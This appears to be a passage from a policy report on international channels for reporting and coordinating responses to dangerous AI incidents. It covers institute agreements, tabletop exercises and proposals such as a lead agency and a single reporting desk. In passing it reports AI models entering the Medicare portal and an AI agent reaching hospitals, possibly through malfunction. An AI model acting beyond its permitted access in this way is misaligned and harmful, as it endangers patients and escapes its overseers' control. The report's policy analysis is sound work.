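The UK and US testing institutes have had a memorandum of understanding since April 2024. According to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), they intend to develop a common approach to testing, run at least one joint test, explore staff exchanges and share information. The official summary doesn't mention emergencies. Any sharing must also comply with each country's laws and with contracts, so a developer's agreement with CAISI could limit what CAISI tells AISI.

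AISI and CAISI also belong to an international network of testing institutes, set up in November 2024. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists ten members, including the EU, France, the UK and the US, but not Germany. In December 2025 the network dropped the word "safety" from its name and made the UK its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

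The network's first joint guidance on testing models doesn't cover how to warn another country that a model is dangerous. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a meeting in Seoul that coincided with the guidance, which covers choosing tests and making results comparable. Canada's institute added advice on when evaluators should withhold details that could help someone build a weapon.

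| Channel | What it is for | Does it cover emergencies? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UK–US memorandum between the testing institutes | Testing, research and sharing information | Not according to the official summary |
| International network of institutes | Better testing methods | No |
| EU–US dialogue between the AI Office and CAISI's predecessor, announced in April 2024 | Technical cooperation on testing | No emergency procedure is known |
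| UK–EU trade agreement of 2020 | Voluntary exchanges about cyber threats, among much else | Partly |
| Police contacts under the Budapest Convention on cybercrime | Preserving evidence and finding suspects | Yes, at any hour, if there may have been a crime |
| Intelligence links, such as those between the NSA and the NCSC | Secret threats | Yes, but each government decides what to share |

The police channel is the most dependable of these, because every member of the Budapest Convention, including the US, Germany and the UK, must keep a contact available day and night. It would be very useful if criminals were using the agent to attack hospitals, but less so if the agent had malfunctioned, because there might be no crime to investigate. British investigators can also send some orders for data directly to American companies, under an agreement in force since 2022. Germany has no such agreement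 with the US.

Newer agreements follow the same pattern as the UK–US memorandum. In May 2026, Australia and the UK agreed to share information about AI capabilities and risks, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). When OpenAI's models entered the Medicare portal the following month, the agreement couldn't help because at first neither government knew it had happened.

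### What the studies and exercises found

Egan and colleagues compared the US government's preparedness for AI risks with the AI Action Plan of July 2025 to find gaps. They found that the plan would improve coordination but didn't explain how officials could change the rules quickly when a model crossed a dangerous threshold. They also thought that developers would voluntarily share less information as the downsides of transparency grew.

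Their main recommendations for an emergency were:

- Make CAISI the lead agency for AI risks, with about 100 staff and $59.2 million a year.
- Set up a standing group on AI and national security, led jointly by the White House science office and the National Security Council.
- Write playbooks in advance that list the legal powers available in each scenario.
- Hold regular exercises with companies and non-profits.
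- Create a full-time review board that can subpoena evidence after an incident.
- Discuss incident response with allies and with adversaries, including China.

A year later, the Super Intelligence Force resembles the proposed standing group, though the director of national intelligence chairs it. CAISI still has at most about a quarter of the proposed budget. The study was an expert review and didn't test whether its proposals would work in a crisis, but its warnings about late and voluntary disclosure look well founded after the Hugging Face and Australian breaches.

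The argument for a review board with subpoena power is based on the record of the Cyber Safety Review Board, which President Biden's administration created to investigate major cyberattacks. Its members were part-time, it couldn't compel companies to cooperate, and it completed only three major investigations. Companies became reluctant to share information during its inquiry into Chinese attacks on telecoms networks, and the Trump administration dismissed its members in early 2025.

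Exercises can show where officials get stuck. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three that RAND Europe developed with AISI and Mila, a Canadian research institute. In Germany, the Netherlands and France, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model from a government-backed developer, for cyberattacks. In the second round, a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, and the officials lost the leverage they had over FlowGPT's developer.

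The officials spent time arguing about whether they were facing a national crisis, because nobody had agreed a threshold beforehand. They didn't know which hospitals or power companies were most exposed, and had to rely on the developer's own account of its model. International negotiations were too slow to help. They also hesitated to act against a company that their own government had funded, and real ministers might hesitate too if a national champion were involved.

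Shamir and colleagues published these findings on 1 July 2026, a month before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. Officials doing the same exercise today could ask the AI Office to demand the developer's records, but they would need to know that it has this power and whom to call.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four US runs of another crisis scenario, each with a simulated meeting of the president's senior security advisers. CISA's two exercises in 2024 included OpenAI and Microsoft, with observers from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. Egan and colleagues' list of participants includes no EU government.

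Fixing the problems an exercise reveals is harder than running the exercise. The US federal government has no formal system for tracking lessons from its national preparedness exercises, according to a Congressional Research Service finding reported by Legis1. Several agencies also run their own exercises without coordinating with one another.

### What would the remedies cost?

Naming a lead agency would tell developers whom to call and stop the FBI, CISA and the Super Intelligence Force from each expecting another to take charge. But agencies would probably fight over the job, and choosing the wrong one could be worse than leaving the choice open. CAISI would understand the model but couldn't give orders. The Force would have the president's attention, but companies might suspect that political loyalties affected its decisions. Vacancies and budget cuts at the lead agency would also weaken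 the whole response.

One reporting point in each jurisdiction would help a developer at midnight more than a long list of state and federal addresses. Its staff would need to recognise a serious report, remove secrets and pass the rest on within about an hour. Staffing even one desk around the clock takes five or six people. A central file of unfixed flaws would also be a target for spies, and companies might report less if prosecutors could use everything in it against them. Congress could make companies more willing to report by limiting the use of early reports in lawsuits, but victims would then find it harder to prove what a company knew.

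Joint exercises would mainly take staff time, which is scarcest in small offices such as the AI Office's evaluation unit. An exercise between the US, the EU and the UK would also raise the question of what each may tell the others, which is a good reason to hold one before an emergency. It could start by checking that each phone number works. From January, New York will require large developers to name a main contact and two backups, and governments could give developers the same in return.

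But some overlap between agencies is useful. The political scientist Martin Landau argued in 1969 that duplication in government can make it more reliable, just as a second engine makes an aircraft safer. If two agencies each had a one-in-five chance of missing a warning, and their mistakes were independent, both would miss it one time in 25. California's DMV could suspend Cruise's permits without waiting for the federal road safety agency, and Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT before the AI Act existed.

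Backup agencies add little protection if they would all miss an incident for the same reason. If CISA, CAISI and the AI Office are all waiting for the same developer to report, adding a fourth agency that relies on the same report won't help. A backup agency is most useful if it has its own source of information, such as victims, independent testers or whistleblowers. Scott Sagan, who studies nuclear security, has also pointed out that people may take less care when they believe someone else is checking.

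Governments could have a single desk for reporting incidents and still let each body keep its own powers, even where they overlap. The desk would send each urgent report to every body that might need to act and name one official to coordinate them. The Hamburg hospital's warning could then reach the AI Office on Monday night. The AI Office might still decide to wait, but it could ask the developer for its records before the agent reached another hospital.
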